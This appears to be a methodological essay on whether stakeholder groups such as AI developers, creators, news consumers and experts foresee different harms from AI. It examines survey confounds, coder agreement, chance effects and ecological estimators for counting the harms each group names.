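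The gap was much larger for some harms than for others. Pew found that 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses. Similar shares of the two groups were highly concerned about faults in what AI produces, such as inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of the experts) and biased decisions (55% of both). Interest or exposure could explain why the experts worried less about job losses, since many of them may expect those losses to fall on other people. The experts may also know something about employment that the public doesn't, though they wouldn't obviously learn it by publishing papers on AI.

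In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 AI practitioners from universities and industry and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. They recruited through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, so neither group is representative. Among practitioners, 31% thought companies should be allowed to train models on copyrighted material without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. Most people in both groups were opposed (64% of practitioners and 90% of the public).

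Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may have a conflict of interest, because easier access to data could help their research and careers. Practitioners may also be more aware of how slow and expensive it is to obtain licences, they suggest. Both explanations seem plausible, but self-interest may not explain every gap in the survey. For example, 74% of the public and 32% of practitioners strongly believed that AI models can't be creative. That gap is even larger, and money has less to do with it. Practitioners may be more willing to call any new combination of ideas creative.

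AI specialists can be less worried than one group and more worried than another. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a comparison in which US voters thought society-wide AI risks were both more likely and more serious than AI experts did. The Delphi researchers warn that subject experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They add that experts who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more concerned than their colleagues. A panel of "AI experts" could look reassuring or alarming depending on whether its organiser invited people who publish on AI or people who work on preventing AI disasters.

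Demographic differences, rather than experience building AI, may explain some of the gap between specialists and the public. Surveys cited in *My Future with My Chatbot* link more positive views of AI to being male, younger, better educated and better paid, and AI specialists probably differ from the public on at least one of these traits.

### Toxicologists with different employers

Developers and consumers differ in so many ways that a gap between the harms they anticipate is hard to interpret. Older research on chemicals comes closer to isolating the effect of position because it compares people in the same profession. *Intuitive Toxicology* (Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) surveyed members of the Society of Toxicology and members of the public about basic ideas in toxicology and how to interpret evidence of chemical risk.

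Researchers found large differences between how toxicologists and the public saw chemicals, as one might expect when only one group has studied the subject. But toxicologists in industry also saw chemicals as more benign than those in universities and government did. Neither a lack of training nor unfamiliar vocabulary can easily explain that difference.

The toxicologists were also sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effects on people. When experts disagree about how to read the basic evidence, an employer's outlook can influence their conclusions more easily. It could arguably influence AI experts even more, since some of the risks on the Delphi list have no past cases to study.

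The survey wasn't an experiment, so employers may not be the cause of the difference. Toxicologists who already think chemicals are fairly safe may be happier to work for a chemical company, and industry toxicologists may deal with different substances. The survey also concerns how people judge risks, so it supports the idea that employers influence ratings, but it gives no reason to think that an industry toxicologist would fail to name cancer as a possible harm.

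### The size of the differences

The first three rows of the table concern harms that people named, chose from a list or discussed. The others concern ratings and opinions.

| Study | Groups compared | What differed | How large the difference was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Users and non-users of generative AI | Non-users named improper data collection more often | Described without a figure; only about 62 non-users |
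| Tantalaki and colleagues | Roles assigned to students | Leading harm when developers evaluate a diagnostic system on unrepresentative data | Increased labour for developers (53%); diminished health and lost opportunity for patients (56% each); no test between roles |
| Ullstein and colleagues | Lay people in different countries | Criticism of facial processing | India and Germany more critical, but at least 75% accepted it under certain requirements |
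| *When Algorithms Meet Artists* | Artists with one another | Whether AI art models are a positive development | 46% agreed, 27% disagreed |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Experts on a given risk and the whole panel | Rank of overreliance and unsafe use | 20th for severity, 8th among top concerns; different questions |
| Pew Research Center | AI experts and US adults | High concern about job losses | 25% and 56% |
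| Pew Research Center | AI experts and US adults | High concern about inaccurate information | 70% and 66%, so little difference |
| Loakman and Lin | AI practitioners and the public | Support for training on copyrighted material without consent | 31% and 4% |
| Loakman and Lin | AI practitioners and the public | Strong belief that AI models can't be creative | 32% and 74% |
| Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic | Toxicologists and the public; toxicologists with different employers | How dangerous they thought chemicals were | Large between toxicologists and the public; industry toxicologists also less worried than their peers |

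## Are the groups different, or were they asked different questions?

Suppose a researcher asks consumers what an AI podcast could do to its listeners, and asks developers what could go wrong with the software behind it. Their answers would differ even if both groups thought alike. Before attributing a difference to stakeholder position, the researcher has to give every group the same task, recruit people who are otherwise similar, and treat their answers the same way. Any other difference between the groups is a confound, meaning it could explain the result just as well.

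The 2023 news study has several confounds, and they don't all bias the result in the same direction. Most come from reasonable decisions about how to get good stories.

### The assigned characters

The most serious confound is that each group had to write about a main character from that group. Consumers, who wrote the most about well-being, therefore had to write about a news consumer, and in a story things usually happen to a news consumer. Tantalaki and colleagues distinguish passive stakeholders, who are affected by a system but don't build or operate it, from active ones, who do. Consumers had to write about a passive stakeholder and developers about an active one. If developers had been required to write about a teenager scrolling through fake images, they might also have ended the story with the character becoming depressed.

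Kieslich and colleagues come close to this explanation when they mention that consumers imagined their characters "in a user-setting". They treat this as a sign of the consumers' distinctive role, even though the instructions specified that setting.

The researchers introduced the rule after their online pilot, but all 30 pilot participants came from the consumer sample, so the pilot gave no evidence that developers or creators also had trouble imagining unfamiliar characters. If all three groups had written about a news consumer, whom everyone can imagine, the task would have been easy and the same for every group, but developers would have had less reason to use what they know about software.

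A Swedish experiment suggests that risk ratings can depend heavily on whose risk people are asked about. Sjöberg (1992), in *Risk Perception and Credibility of Risk Communication*, randomly divided 395 people into groups that rated risks to themselves, to their family and friends, to Swedes in general, or to others. Ratings of personal risk differed greatly from ratings of risk to people in general, with ratings for family and friends in between. The experiment compared only ratings, so it doesn't establish that the groups would name different harms.

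*Farsight* (2024) provides closer evidence. It tested a tool that shows people AI-generated descriptions of possible harms while they prototype AI applications. Before using such aids, most participants started from ways the system could fail. Afterwards, those who had used the tool thought more about people whom the system affects indirectly and about harms that lead to further harms, even though their jobs were the same.

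Still, the assigned character can't have determined every harm that participants described. Consumers named all five labour harms, although a news consumer has no particular reason to lose a job in the media. One consumer wrote about a man who finds his own drawing in AI output. The only quotation Kieslich and colleagues print for well-being comes from a developer's story, in which a man called Artur faces public outrage despite protesting his innocence. Stories have supporting characters, and some participants may have interpreted the rule loosely. The rule probably exaggerated the differences between the groups without creating all of them.

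The questionnaire may have added to this effect by encouraging people to write as representatives of their jobs. Participants had to state their employment sector before they wrote anything, and the instructions asked them to draw on their personal or professional experience.

### Overlapping groups

Kieslich and colleagues defined the groups loosely enough that some of the consumers may have worked in technology. Such overlap usually makes real differences look smaller. Suppose, for example, that 40% of consumers with no background in technology would mention a well-being harm, compared with 10% of developers. If a fifth of the consumer group worked in technology and wrote like developers, the consumers' figure would fall to 34%, and the gap would shrink from 30 percentage points to 24. The researchers asked all participants for their employment sector, so anyone with the data could check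 how many consumers worked in technology.

The overlap can't be removed completely, because developers and creators also follow the news. In practice, the study compared people recruited for a particular kind of job with people recruited regardless of job. This may have given the consumers an advantage unrelated to consuming news. The developers all worked in one sector, whereas the consumers could be nurses, students or accountants, and a group with more varied jobs might well produce a longer list of harms. Eleven of the fifty harms appeared only in consumers' stories. An organiser might conclude from this that a panel needs consumers when it needs people from many lines of work.

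All three groups were also people who take surveys for modest pay. Dai notes that a typical academic study on Prolific pays up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that researchers don't know how this affects who takes part. Kieslich and colleagues based their payment on the Dutch minimum wage and paid £11 for a task that took at least 20 minutes. A well-paid machine learning engineer has little financial reason to accept. If the platform attracts similar people from every occupation, its developers and consumers will resemble each other more than developers and consumers in general do.

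### Age, education and nationality

The consumers were also a few years younger on average than the other groups, and about 60% of them had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 73% of the creators and 77% of the developers.

*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) summarises earlier surveys which found that older people and people with less formal education worry more about AI. The consumers' age should therefore have made them slightly less worried than the other groups, and their education slightly more worried, so the two effects may partly cancel out. How worried people are is also weak evidence of which harms they name, because a more worried person may name the same harm and describe it in darker terms.

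Sex is unlikely to explain the results, because women made up 46% or 47% of every group. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Checking in on the “white male effect” for risk perception* describes a tendency, first reported in 1994, for white men to be less concerned about all kinds of risk than women and minorities are. A sample of developers that reflected the industry's shortage of women could have looked relaxed about AI for this reason alone. Similar proportions of women may not remove the problem entirely. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) found that the gender gap in generative AI use is much larger in some groups than in others, because worry about AI's risks interacts with age, education and digital literacy. If the gap in worry is also uneven, it may be smaller between women and men who write software than between women and men in the consumer group.

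The groups were less balanced in nationality. Besides the difference in the share of Polish participants, ten of the 35 consumers lived in Portugal, compared with two of the 41 creators. This uneven mix of countries could shift the political harms identified in either direction.

### Removed stories

The researchers kept 67% of the consumers' stories, 79% of the creators' and 83% of the developers'. The consumers' share was lower mostly because they wrote three times as many off-topic stories as either of the other groups.

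Removing stories probably shortened the consumers' list of harms, since it left fewer stories in which they could have named one. But removing the off-topic writers could also make the consumers look more like the developers, and better at foresight than ordinary consumers are. An organiser who invited 52 consumers to a real panel would have to expect some irrelevant answers.

Removing stories that a chatbot may have written should make the comparison fairer, because chatbots tend to produce similar plots whoever uses them, which would make the groups look more alike. The detection software was less accurate for languages other than English. Kieslich and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because someone who pasted the study's English instructions into a chatbot would get an English story. But if one group wrote in its native languages more often, it might contain more undetected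 chatbot stories. Coding all 156 stories and comparing the results with those for the 119 that were kept would show how much the removals mattered.

### Writing, translation and the bonus

Creators named the fewest harms in their 300-word stories, even though they write for a living or used to. Perhaps skilled writers develop one harm into a good plot, while less practised writers mention several in passing. If so, the creators knew of more harms than their stories included. Asking participants to list further harms after finishing their stories would reduce this problem.

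The bonus for the best stories may have had a similar effect. Participants knew that the researchers would reward creativity, which gave them a reason to choose unusual harms over obvious ones. When people choose more unusual harms, more of those harms will appear in only one group by chance. But the researchers would also reward plausibility, which encourages writers to choose familiar harms. Creators may have responded to the bonus more than the other groups, since they had a better chance of winning it.

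Machine translation probably hides more differences than it creates, because it can turn a precise professional term into a general one. It could also create a false difference if it worded the same worry in two ways and the researchers coded them differently. The study doesn't report how many people in each group wrote in English, so readers can't tell which group translation affected most.

The shared briefing about errors, attribution and bias most likely made the lists more similar. It may have influenced some participants more than others, because people who knew little about generative AI had more reason than developers to rely on the briefing.

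### The older dispute over experts and the public

Risk researchers have had a similar argument about experts and lay people. *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed nine studies comparing the two and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones social and demographic differences could explain the gaps between the groups' judgements.

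Thomson, Önkal and colleagues (2004) report in *Aviation Risk Perception* that none of the nine studies had tried to match experts and lay people on age, education, income, culture or sex. They cite a Dutch study of the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Of the computer experts, 93% were men, compared with 63% of the public. The experts were also ten years younger on average, and 88% of them were highly educated, compared with 41% of the public. Any difference between the groups' views could therefore have come mostly from sex, age or education rather than knowledge of computing.

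The survey of toxicologists by Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic was one of the nine. The same criticism applies to its comparison between toxicologists and the public, but applies less to its comparison between toxicologists with different employers, because those toxicologists had similar training.

Another part of the critique is even closer to the problem with the news study. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, discuss an influential 1985 study in which 15 experts and three lay groups rated the risk of dying from 30 hazards, such as smoking and nuclear power. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Wright and colleagues argue that the experts took "risk" as a request to estimate deaths, whereas lay people may also have considered whether a person chooses the hazard or can control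 it. When the 1985 researchers asked about those qualities directly, the two groups gave similar answers.

People can interpret the same question differently. In the news study, "negative impacts for the news environment" could mean inaccurate articles to a journalist and distressed readers to someone else. The type of question can also matter. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) reports that, among 139 students, those in computing and data science showed more awareness of AI risks than other students when asked directly. When the students rated risks in concrete scenarios, the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.148).

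Later studies suggest that some differences remain under better controls. Thomson and colleagues compared 36 experienced helicopter pilots with 28 trainees, all of them Turkish men who had attended the same military academy and aviation school. The trainees rated five of 13 incidents as significantly riskier than the experienced pilots did, including lightning strikes and collisions with birds. The experienced pilots' ratings were also slightly closer to the actual frequency of the incidents (an average correlation of 0.29, compared with −0.04 for the trainees). But the experienced pilots were about 11 years older on average, so age could explain part of the gap.

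Wright and colleagues compared life insurance underwriters with students. Both groups overestimated how often various events kill people, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better only at some tasks, such as judging how many times more likely one cause of death was than another.

Sjöberg (2006), in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, concludes that experts generally perceive risks much as the public does, except that they judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. If he is right, people recruited from the technology sector at large should judge risks much as consumers do, and only people responsible for the newsroom's AI tool should judge its risks differently. The developers in the news study may therefore have been the wrong people to study for an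 effect of position.

### Crossing positions with characters

A better experiment would ask people in each of the three positions to write about each of the three characters, giving nine combinations. The news study covered only the three in which writers and characters matched. The table uses invented figures to show why those three aren't enough. Each figure is the share of stories that mention a well-being harm, and the combinations the news study covered are in bold.

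| What matters | Writers | Consumer character | Creator character | Developer character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the character | Consumers | **40%** | 20% | 10% |
| | Creators | 40% | **20%** | 10% |
| | Developers | 40% | 20% | **10%** |
| Only the writer's position | Consumers | **40%** | 40% | 40% |
| | Creators | 20% | **20%** | 20% |
| | Developers | 10% | 10% | **10%** |

The bold figures are the same in both halves, so the news study would have produced the same results whichever explanation was true. The explanations lead to different figures only in the other six combinations.

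Other explanations predict different patterns:

- If age, education or nationality is responsible, the gap between positions should shrink when researchers compare people who are similar in these respects.
- If people need a familiar character to use what they know, each group should name the most harms when writing about its own kind.
- If everyone relies on the briefing or the same news stories, all nine combinations should look much alike.
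- If consumers did well because their jobs were so varied, a group of consumers from a single unrelated occupation, such as teaching, should lose the advantage.

Researchers would assign the characters at random and keep everything else in the prompt the same. This is practical in an online survey. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, each participant read stories about three randomly assigned kinds of harm.

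The people who code the stories shouldn't know which group each writer belongs to, because someone who expects developers to worry about hacking may be quicker to find it in a developer's story. Hiding the group would have achieved little in the news study, where the main character usually revealed it, but in the crossed design the main character no longer does. Vocabulary might still reveal some developers, so the researchers could ask coders to guess each writer's group and check whether they are right more often than the one time in three expected by chance.

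With 40 usable stories for each combination, the researchers would need 360. If they discarded stories at the same rate as Kieslich and colleagues, they would have to collect about 470, which would cost roughly £5,200 at £11 each. That is about three times what the original stories cost, but each position would have 120 stories instead of about 40.

The design would bring back the problem from the pilot, because some consumers would have to imagine a software developer's working life. Giving everyone a short description of the character's day would help, provided it didn't suggest any harms.

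Randomly assigning characters also doesn't randomize people's jobs. In Sjöberg's 1992 paper, Swedish students aged 18 and 19 who had chosen science or technology courses were much less concerned about nuclear technology than other students, although they hadn't yet acquired any expert knowledge. Developers might likewise have been relaxed about technology before they became developers. If a gap remained in the crossed study, it would show that developers and consumers foresee different harms, but not that their jobs caused the difference.

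Matching can also go too far. Selecting consumers who know as much about AI as developers do would remove part of what makes developers different. Thomson and colleagues make a similar point about the millennium bug study: computer experts were typically young, educated men, so a matched sample would have been less typical of the groups it represented. Matching on age and country seems safe, but matching on technical knowledge would instead test whether developers differ from consumers who know as much as they do.

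### When the cause doesn't matter

An assessor who only wants a longer list of risks can reasonably ignore much of this. If only consumers writing about consumers bring up mental harm, it still goes on the list, whether it came from their experience or from the instructions. Kieslich and colleagues wanted to collect varied expectations, and writing about familiar characters probably helped participants use what they knew.

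This is a good defence of a list already collected, but it helps less in planning the next one. If the choice of character made the difference, the organiser could ask the firm's own developers to write three stories each, about a listener, a reporter and an engineer. But those developers would keep missing the same harms, however many characters they tried, if the difference came from the writer's position, and the organiser would have to pay outsiders to write stories.

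An organiser who doesn't know whether the participants' own positions or their assigned characters lengthened the list of risks can recruit people in several positions and assign the characters at random. This adds little to the work of recruiting, and comparing the stories would help show which it was.

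## How should the harms that each group names be counted?

After recruiting comparable groups and giving them the same task, researchers still have to count the harms in the groups' stories. The counts depend on how finely the researchers divide harms into categories, who reads the stories and how many stories each group wrote. Any of these can make groups that think alike look different.

### From a story to a code

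In one consumer's story from the 2023 news study, false news causes panic on global markets because AI's speed "compromised the verification process". A coder could label this as misinformation, errors, a lack of fact-checking or all three. Kieslich and colleagues use the passage as an example of a political harm, and their table lists a lack of fact-checking only for creators and developers. If they had also coded this passage as a lack of fact-checking, the table would have listed that harm for all three groups, including consumers.

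Narrow codes tend to create differences between groups. "Errors" appeared in all three groups' stories, but a coder could split that code into invented quotes, wrong figures and bad translations. Each of these would be rarer than errors in general, so more of them would appear in only one group by chance. Broad codes hide differences. All three groups wrote about well-being, but only consumers' stories received the code for mental harm.

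Some of the fifty published codes are close enough that another researcher might have merged them:

| Codes that could be merged | Groups before merging | Groups after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking; cybersecurity | Developers; consumers | Both |
| Loss of control; machine autonomy | Developers; consumers | Both |
| Journalistic integrity; ethics | Developers; consumers | Both |
| Information chaos; loss of orientation | Creators; consumers | Both |
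| Literacy; critical engagement | All three; consumers | All three |

These five mergers would leave the stories unchanged but reduce the number of harms found in only one group from 20 out of 50 to 11 out of 45 (six for consumers, three for creators and two for developers).

The right level of detail for coding harms depends on the purpose. For an impact assessment, it is sensible to keep two codes separate if the harms have different victims or need different remedies. Researchers should settle such rules before they compare the groups, or they may split codes in ways that make their groups look distinctive.

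Some qualitative researchers object to this kind of counting altogether. Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, criticised a tool for calculating how many participants a study of themes needs, arguing that its quantitative logic conflicts with the exploratory spirit of much of this research. That is a fair defence of reading stories for insight, but anyone who writes that consumers raised a harm and developers didn't is already counting, because the claim means that no developers raised it.

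### Agreement between coders

If two people code the same stories separately, researchers can check how far the codes depend on the reader. The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which they agree, but two coders who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The figures in a worked example from *Interrater agreement* (2012) could describe two coders deciding whether each of 100 stories mentions job loss. Both say yes to 40 stories and no to 35, so they agree on 75%. One coder says yes to 55 stories and the other to 50. Coders who said yes that often at random would agree on 0.55 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.50 = 50% of the stories. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50. On a scale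 reproduced in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, that counts as moderate, and "good" starts at 0.61.

Kappa also depends on how common the harm is. If two coders each find hacking in two of 30 stories, but only one of those stories is the same, they agree on 28 of the 30 (93%). Yet kappa is only 0.46, because two people who almost always say no will agree most of the time by chance. Of the three stories in which either coder saw hacking, they agreed on only one. Which group looks distinctive depends on the rare harms, so a single overall agreement figure isn't much help. Researchers should report agreement for each code, or at least for the rare ones together.

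In the news study, one person coded three-quarters of the stories alone, and all three researchers read the coded passages. The other two could therefore object to a wrong label but couldn't spot a passage that the first coder had overlooked.

Overlooking a passage can change the result for a rare harm, but matters little for one that appears in thirty stories. Suppose one consumer and one developer mention a harm, and the coder has a 20% chance of overlooking each passage. The harm then has a 64% chance of being credited to both groups, a 32% chance of being credited to only one, and a 4% chance of being missed entirely. So a third of such harms that are listed would wrongly appear to have been named by only one group.

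Barnett and Diakopoulos (2022), in *Crowdsourcing Impacts*, used a more careful procedure for a simpler task, which was to judge whether online workers' explanations of their ratings were clear enough to use. Two people judged 400 explanations and reached a kappa of 0.63. After discussing their disagreements, they judged 200 new ones and reached 0.80. One of them then judged another 1,900 alone. A study of harms could do the same, though a second reader would still need to check any new codes that appear late.

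### Harms that only one group names

Even if every response is coded correctly, a rare harm can appear in only one group by chance. Suppose 2% of people in each group would mention a certain harm. The chance that nobody mentions it is 0.98³⁵ = 49% among 35 consumers, 44% among 41 creators and 42% among 43 developers. The chance that only consumers mention it is then 0.51 × 0.44 × 0.42, or about 9%. Adding the equivalent figures for creators (12%) and developers (13%) gives a 33% chance that only one group mentions it. The chance that at least one group mentions it is 91%, so a harm that appears has a 37% chance of appearing in only one group.

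| People who would mention the harm, in every group | Chance that it appears in only one group, if it appears at all |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 64% |
| 2 in 100 | 37% |
| 5 in 100 | 5% |
| 10 in 100 | 0.1% |

When only one group names a harm, that is therefore good evidence of a difference between the groups if many of that group's members name it, but very weak evidence if only one or two do. The letters in the published table don't show which case applies.

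It is also hard to interpret a harm's absence from a group's stories. Even if none of 35 consumers mentions a harm, as many as 8% of such consumers might, because a sample of 35 would miss a harm that common one time in twenty. For the creators and developers, the upper limit is about 7%.

The 20 harms that only one group named don't by themselves show that the groups think differently, because chance alone could produce a very similar split. If every harm had the same 2% chance of appearing in any story, about 18 of the 50 harms would be named by one group, 23 by two and 9 by all three. The actual split was 20, 21 and 9. The match is partly a coincidence, because 50 harms at 2% each would average only one harm per story, and many stories contained several. A more realistic model would mix common and very rare harms.

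One precaution, at least when comparing groups, is to ignore harms that only one person names, but this requires more participants. In *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, Fugard and Potts (2015) calculate that if one person in ten would raise a theme, a study needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of seeing it at least twice. By the same calculation, a harm that 2% of people would raise requires about 150 participants in each group. Braun and Clarke have criticised Fugard and Potts's tool for making these calculations.

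### Did consumers name more than their share?

Chance explains the number of harms named by only one group better than it explains which group named them. The consumers had the fewest stories, so by chance they should also have the fewest harms that only they named. At a rate of 2 in 100, the 20 one-group harms should split into about 5.6 for consumers, 7.0 for creators and 7.5 for developers. The published table has 11 for consumers, 4 for creators and 5 for developers.

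If each harm named by only one group were assigned to a group independently, consumers would have 11 or more of the 20 only about 1% of the time. Any of the three groups might have stood out, so a fairer figure is about 3%. The result hardly depends on the assumption that 2% of people would mention each harm, because the consumers' expected share stays between 25% and 29% when that figure is anywhere from 1% to 5%.

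However, codes from the same story aren't independent. One consumer's unusual story about a man who can't tell which news to believe, gives up on news and becomes depressed might add loss of orientation, media fatigue and mental harm to the consumers' column. If the 20 harms came in pairs from ten stories, the consumers' result would be like getting five or six of ten draws, which would happen between 3% and 12% of the time.

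The count also depends on how finely the harms are divided. After the five mergers suggested above, consumers would account for six of the 11 harms that only one group named, compared with about three expected by chance. Chance alone would give them six or more about 6% of the time, even if the harms were independent.

So the consumers' excess is suggestive, and harder to dismiss than the total of 20. But it wouldn't show that being a consumer caused the difference, because the groups had different instructions and the consumers had a wider range of jobs.

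### Comparing how often groups name a harm

Readers would learn more from a count of how many people in each group name a harm than from the published letters, but comparing such counts requires large groups.

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Suppose 20% of developers and 40% of consumers would mention a harm. At the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 82 people per group for 80% power. With 39 per group, close to the size of the groups in the news study, they would have a roughly 50% chance of detecting this gap, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be only weak evidence that the two groups are equally likely to mention the harm.

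Detecting smaller gaps takes far more people. Researchers would need about 200 people per group to detect a difference if 10% of one group and 20% of the other named a harm, and about 1,140 per group if the shares were 2% and 4%. Comparing frequencies directly is therefore rarely practical for rare harms.

Researchers also have to allow for the number of comparisons. If they test fifty harms at the 5% threshold and the groups don't differ on any, they should still expect up to two or three significant results by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here. Detecting the gap between 20% and 40% with 80% power then takes about 178 people per group instead of 82.

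A less demanding approach is to choose three or four harms in advance, ideally ones for which the explanations of the groups' differences predict different results, and test only those. Researchers can still describe the other harms, as long as they present any differences between groups as ideas to test in the next study.

### Borrowing from ecology

Ecologists face much the same problem when they compare the number of species in two forests. They never see every species, and they find more the longer they look. *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Species Diversity, and Biotic Similarity* (Gotelli and Chao, 2013) explains several methods that can be applied here if each story is treated as a plot of land and each harm as a species.

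As an invented example, six consumers and four developers write about an AI news podcast. The table shows how many stories mention each harm.

| Harm | Consumers' stories (6) | Developers' stories (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotes | 5 | 3 |
| Job loss | 3 | 2 |
| Mistrust of the news | 2 | 1 |
| Distracted driving | 1 | 0 |
| Addiction | 1 | 0 |
| Harassment of a source | 1 | 0 |
| Hacking | 0 | 1 |
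| **Different harms named** | **6** | **4** |

Consumers named two more harms, but they also wrote two more stories. An accumulation curve shows how the list of harms grows as researchers add stories, averaged over every possible order of the stories.

| Stories read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named by consumers | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Harms named by developers | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 4.0 | – | – |

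The curve rises quickly while people name the common harms, then flattens. The consumers' sixth story still adds an average of half a new harm, so their list is probably incomplete.

**Rarefaction** compares the groups at the size of the smaller one, here four stories each. Researchers calculate the chance that a random four of the consumers' six stories would miss each harm. Each of the three harms that appear in only one story has a 1/3 chance of being missed, because two of the six stories are left out. Mistrust appears in two stories and is missed only if both are left out, a 1/15 chance. The two more common harms can't be missed. The expected number of harms is therefore 6 − 3 × 1/3 − 1/15 = 4.9, which reduces the consumers' lead from two harms to 0.9.

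The general formula, for R stories of which Yᵢ mention harm i, is:

**expected harms in r stories = harms observed − Σ C(R − Yᵢ, r) / C(R, r)**

Here C(R, r) is the number of ways to choose r stories from R. In the news study, rarefaction would increase the consumers' lead, because they named the most harms in the fewest stories.

Gotelli and Chao warn that the comparison is valid only if the samples were collected in comparable ways. Ecologists can't compare forest insects caught in pitfall traps with prairie insects attracted by bait. Giving each group a different main character to write about raises the same problem, which rarefaction can't fix.

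**The Chao estimator** is used to estimate how many harms nobody named. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) includes a simpler calculation with similar logic. If one person lists 15 illnesses, another lists 31 and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 15 × 31 / 5 = 93. A smaller overlap gives a higher estimate of how many illnesses neither person mentioned.

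With many lists, the rarest items carry most of the information. Gotelli and Chao trace this idea to the wartime codebreaking of Alan Turing and I. J. Good. As Chao and Colwell (2017) recount in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao’s inequality*, Chao derived the version used here in 1987 as a lower bound on the size of a population. If Q₁ harms appear in exactly one story and Q₂ in exactly two:

**estimated total = harms observed + ((R − 1) / R) × Q₁² / (2Q₂)**

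This gives 6 + (5/6) × 3² / (2 × 1) = 9.75 for the consumers and 4 + (3/4) × 2² / (2 × 1) = 5.5 for the developers. The standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in each estimate, are about 6.0 and 2.9, so ten stories are far too few to tell whether the gap of 4.25 reflects a real difference between the groups.

The news study's table doesn't give the number of stories behind each letter, so readers can only make a crude estimate of the unnamed harms by treating each group as one very long story. With 20 harms named by only one group and 21 by exactly two, the formula gives an estimate of at least 56 harms in total, six of them unnamed. After the five mergers, the estimate falls to fewer than two unnamed harms, so it depends heavily on coding decisions.

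Estimates of how many items a full list would contain are also unstable when the subject is open-ended. Weller and colleagues analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic. When 33 people listed fruits, they named 62, and two methods estimated the full list at 53 and 73. When 36 people listed the characteristics of a good leader, they named 151, and the same methods estimated 261 and 1,165. AI harms are surely closer to leadership than to fruit in how open-ended they are.

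A **permutation test** checks whether a difference between groups could easily be due to chance. Researchers pool all the stories, reassign the group labels at random many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. In the podcast example, four harms appear in only one story each, and consumers wrote three of those four stories. Of the 210 ways to label six of the ten stories as consumers', 95 (45%) give consumers at least three of the four, so chance could easily explain their lead in one-off harms.

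Counting one-group harms is also flawed, because a harm that only one person mentions will belong to one group however researchers shuffle the labels. These four harms therefore provide no evidence about whether the groups differ. Because researchers shuffle whole stories, harms from the same story stay together, and the test accounts for their dependence. Researchers could run this test on Kieslich and colleagues' coded stories, and its result would be better than the rough percentages above.

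The **Shannon index** measures how widely a group spreads its mentions across different harms. If pᵢ is harm i's share of the group's mentions, the index is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. The quantity e^H is the number of equally common harms that would give the same index. It is 4.9 for the consumers, who named six harms, and 3.6 for the developers, who named four.

Gotelli and Chao show why this matters with two imaginary woods, each with 20 tree species. In one wood every species is equally common, and in the other a single species makes up 81% of the trees. Two samples of 20 trees from the even wood contained 15 and 13 species, while two from the uneven wood contained three and four. Creators who mostly wrote about the same well-known threats could likewise have produced a short list even if they knew of just as many harms. A serious drawback of the index for impact assessment is that it gives little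 weight to a harm that only one person mentions, even if that harm could kill someone.

### When to stop collecting

Qualitative researchers often stop recruiting at "saturation", when new interviews produce few or no new ideas. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* (Guest, Namey and Chen, 2020) proposes comparing the number of new codes in the latest interviews with the number in an initial set. Researchers often stop when the ratio falls to 5% or less. *Resident and Family Carer Perspectives* used this method in a study of Australian aged care homes, where new codes fell from 22 in the first interview with a family carer to none by the fifth. Five interviews can be enough to learn the main concerns, but they have a 59% chance of missing a concern that one carer in ten would raise.

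Weller and colleagues set a different standard, the point at which another person would add less than one new item on average. Reaching it took a median of 75 people, with a range from 15 to 194. They also found that asking each person for more answers was an efficient alternative to asking more people. Ten people who listed everything they could think of produced 95% of the most prominent ideas, but ten people limited to three answers each produced only 53%. These results suggest that asking each person for a single short story is an inefficient way to learn which harms a group knows about.

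### Five reviewers for each government algorithm

Barnett and Diakopoulos produced an early example of an accumulation curve for the effects of algorithms. They used ratings given between June 2019 and January 2022 by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Five workers rated each of 765 algorithms in a database of tools used by US governments. Each worker rated how far they agreed that the tool could have negative impacts on society and explained why.

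Barnett and Diakopoulos removed unclear explanations, which left an average of 3.43 per tool. Only 20% of the tools still had all five. Software sorted the explanations into 53 topics, which the researchers merged into 21. They then counted how many topics each additional reviewer added.

| Reviewers | Topics found, on average | Added by the last reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
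| 3 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 0.9 |

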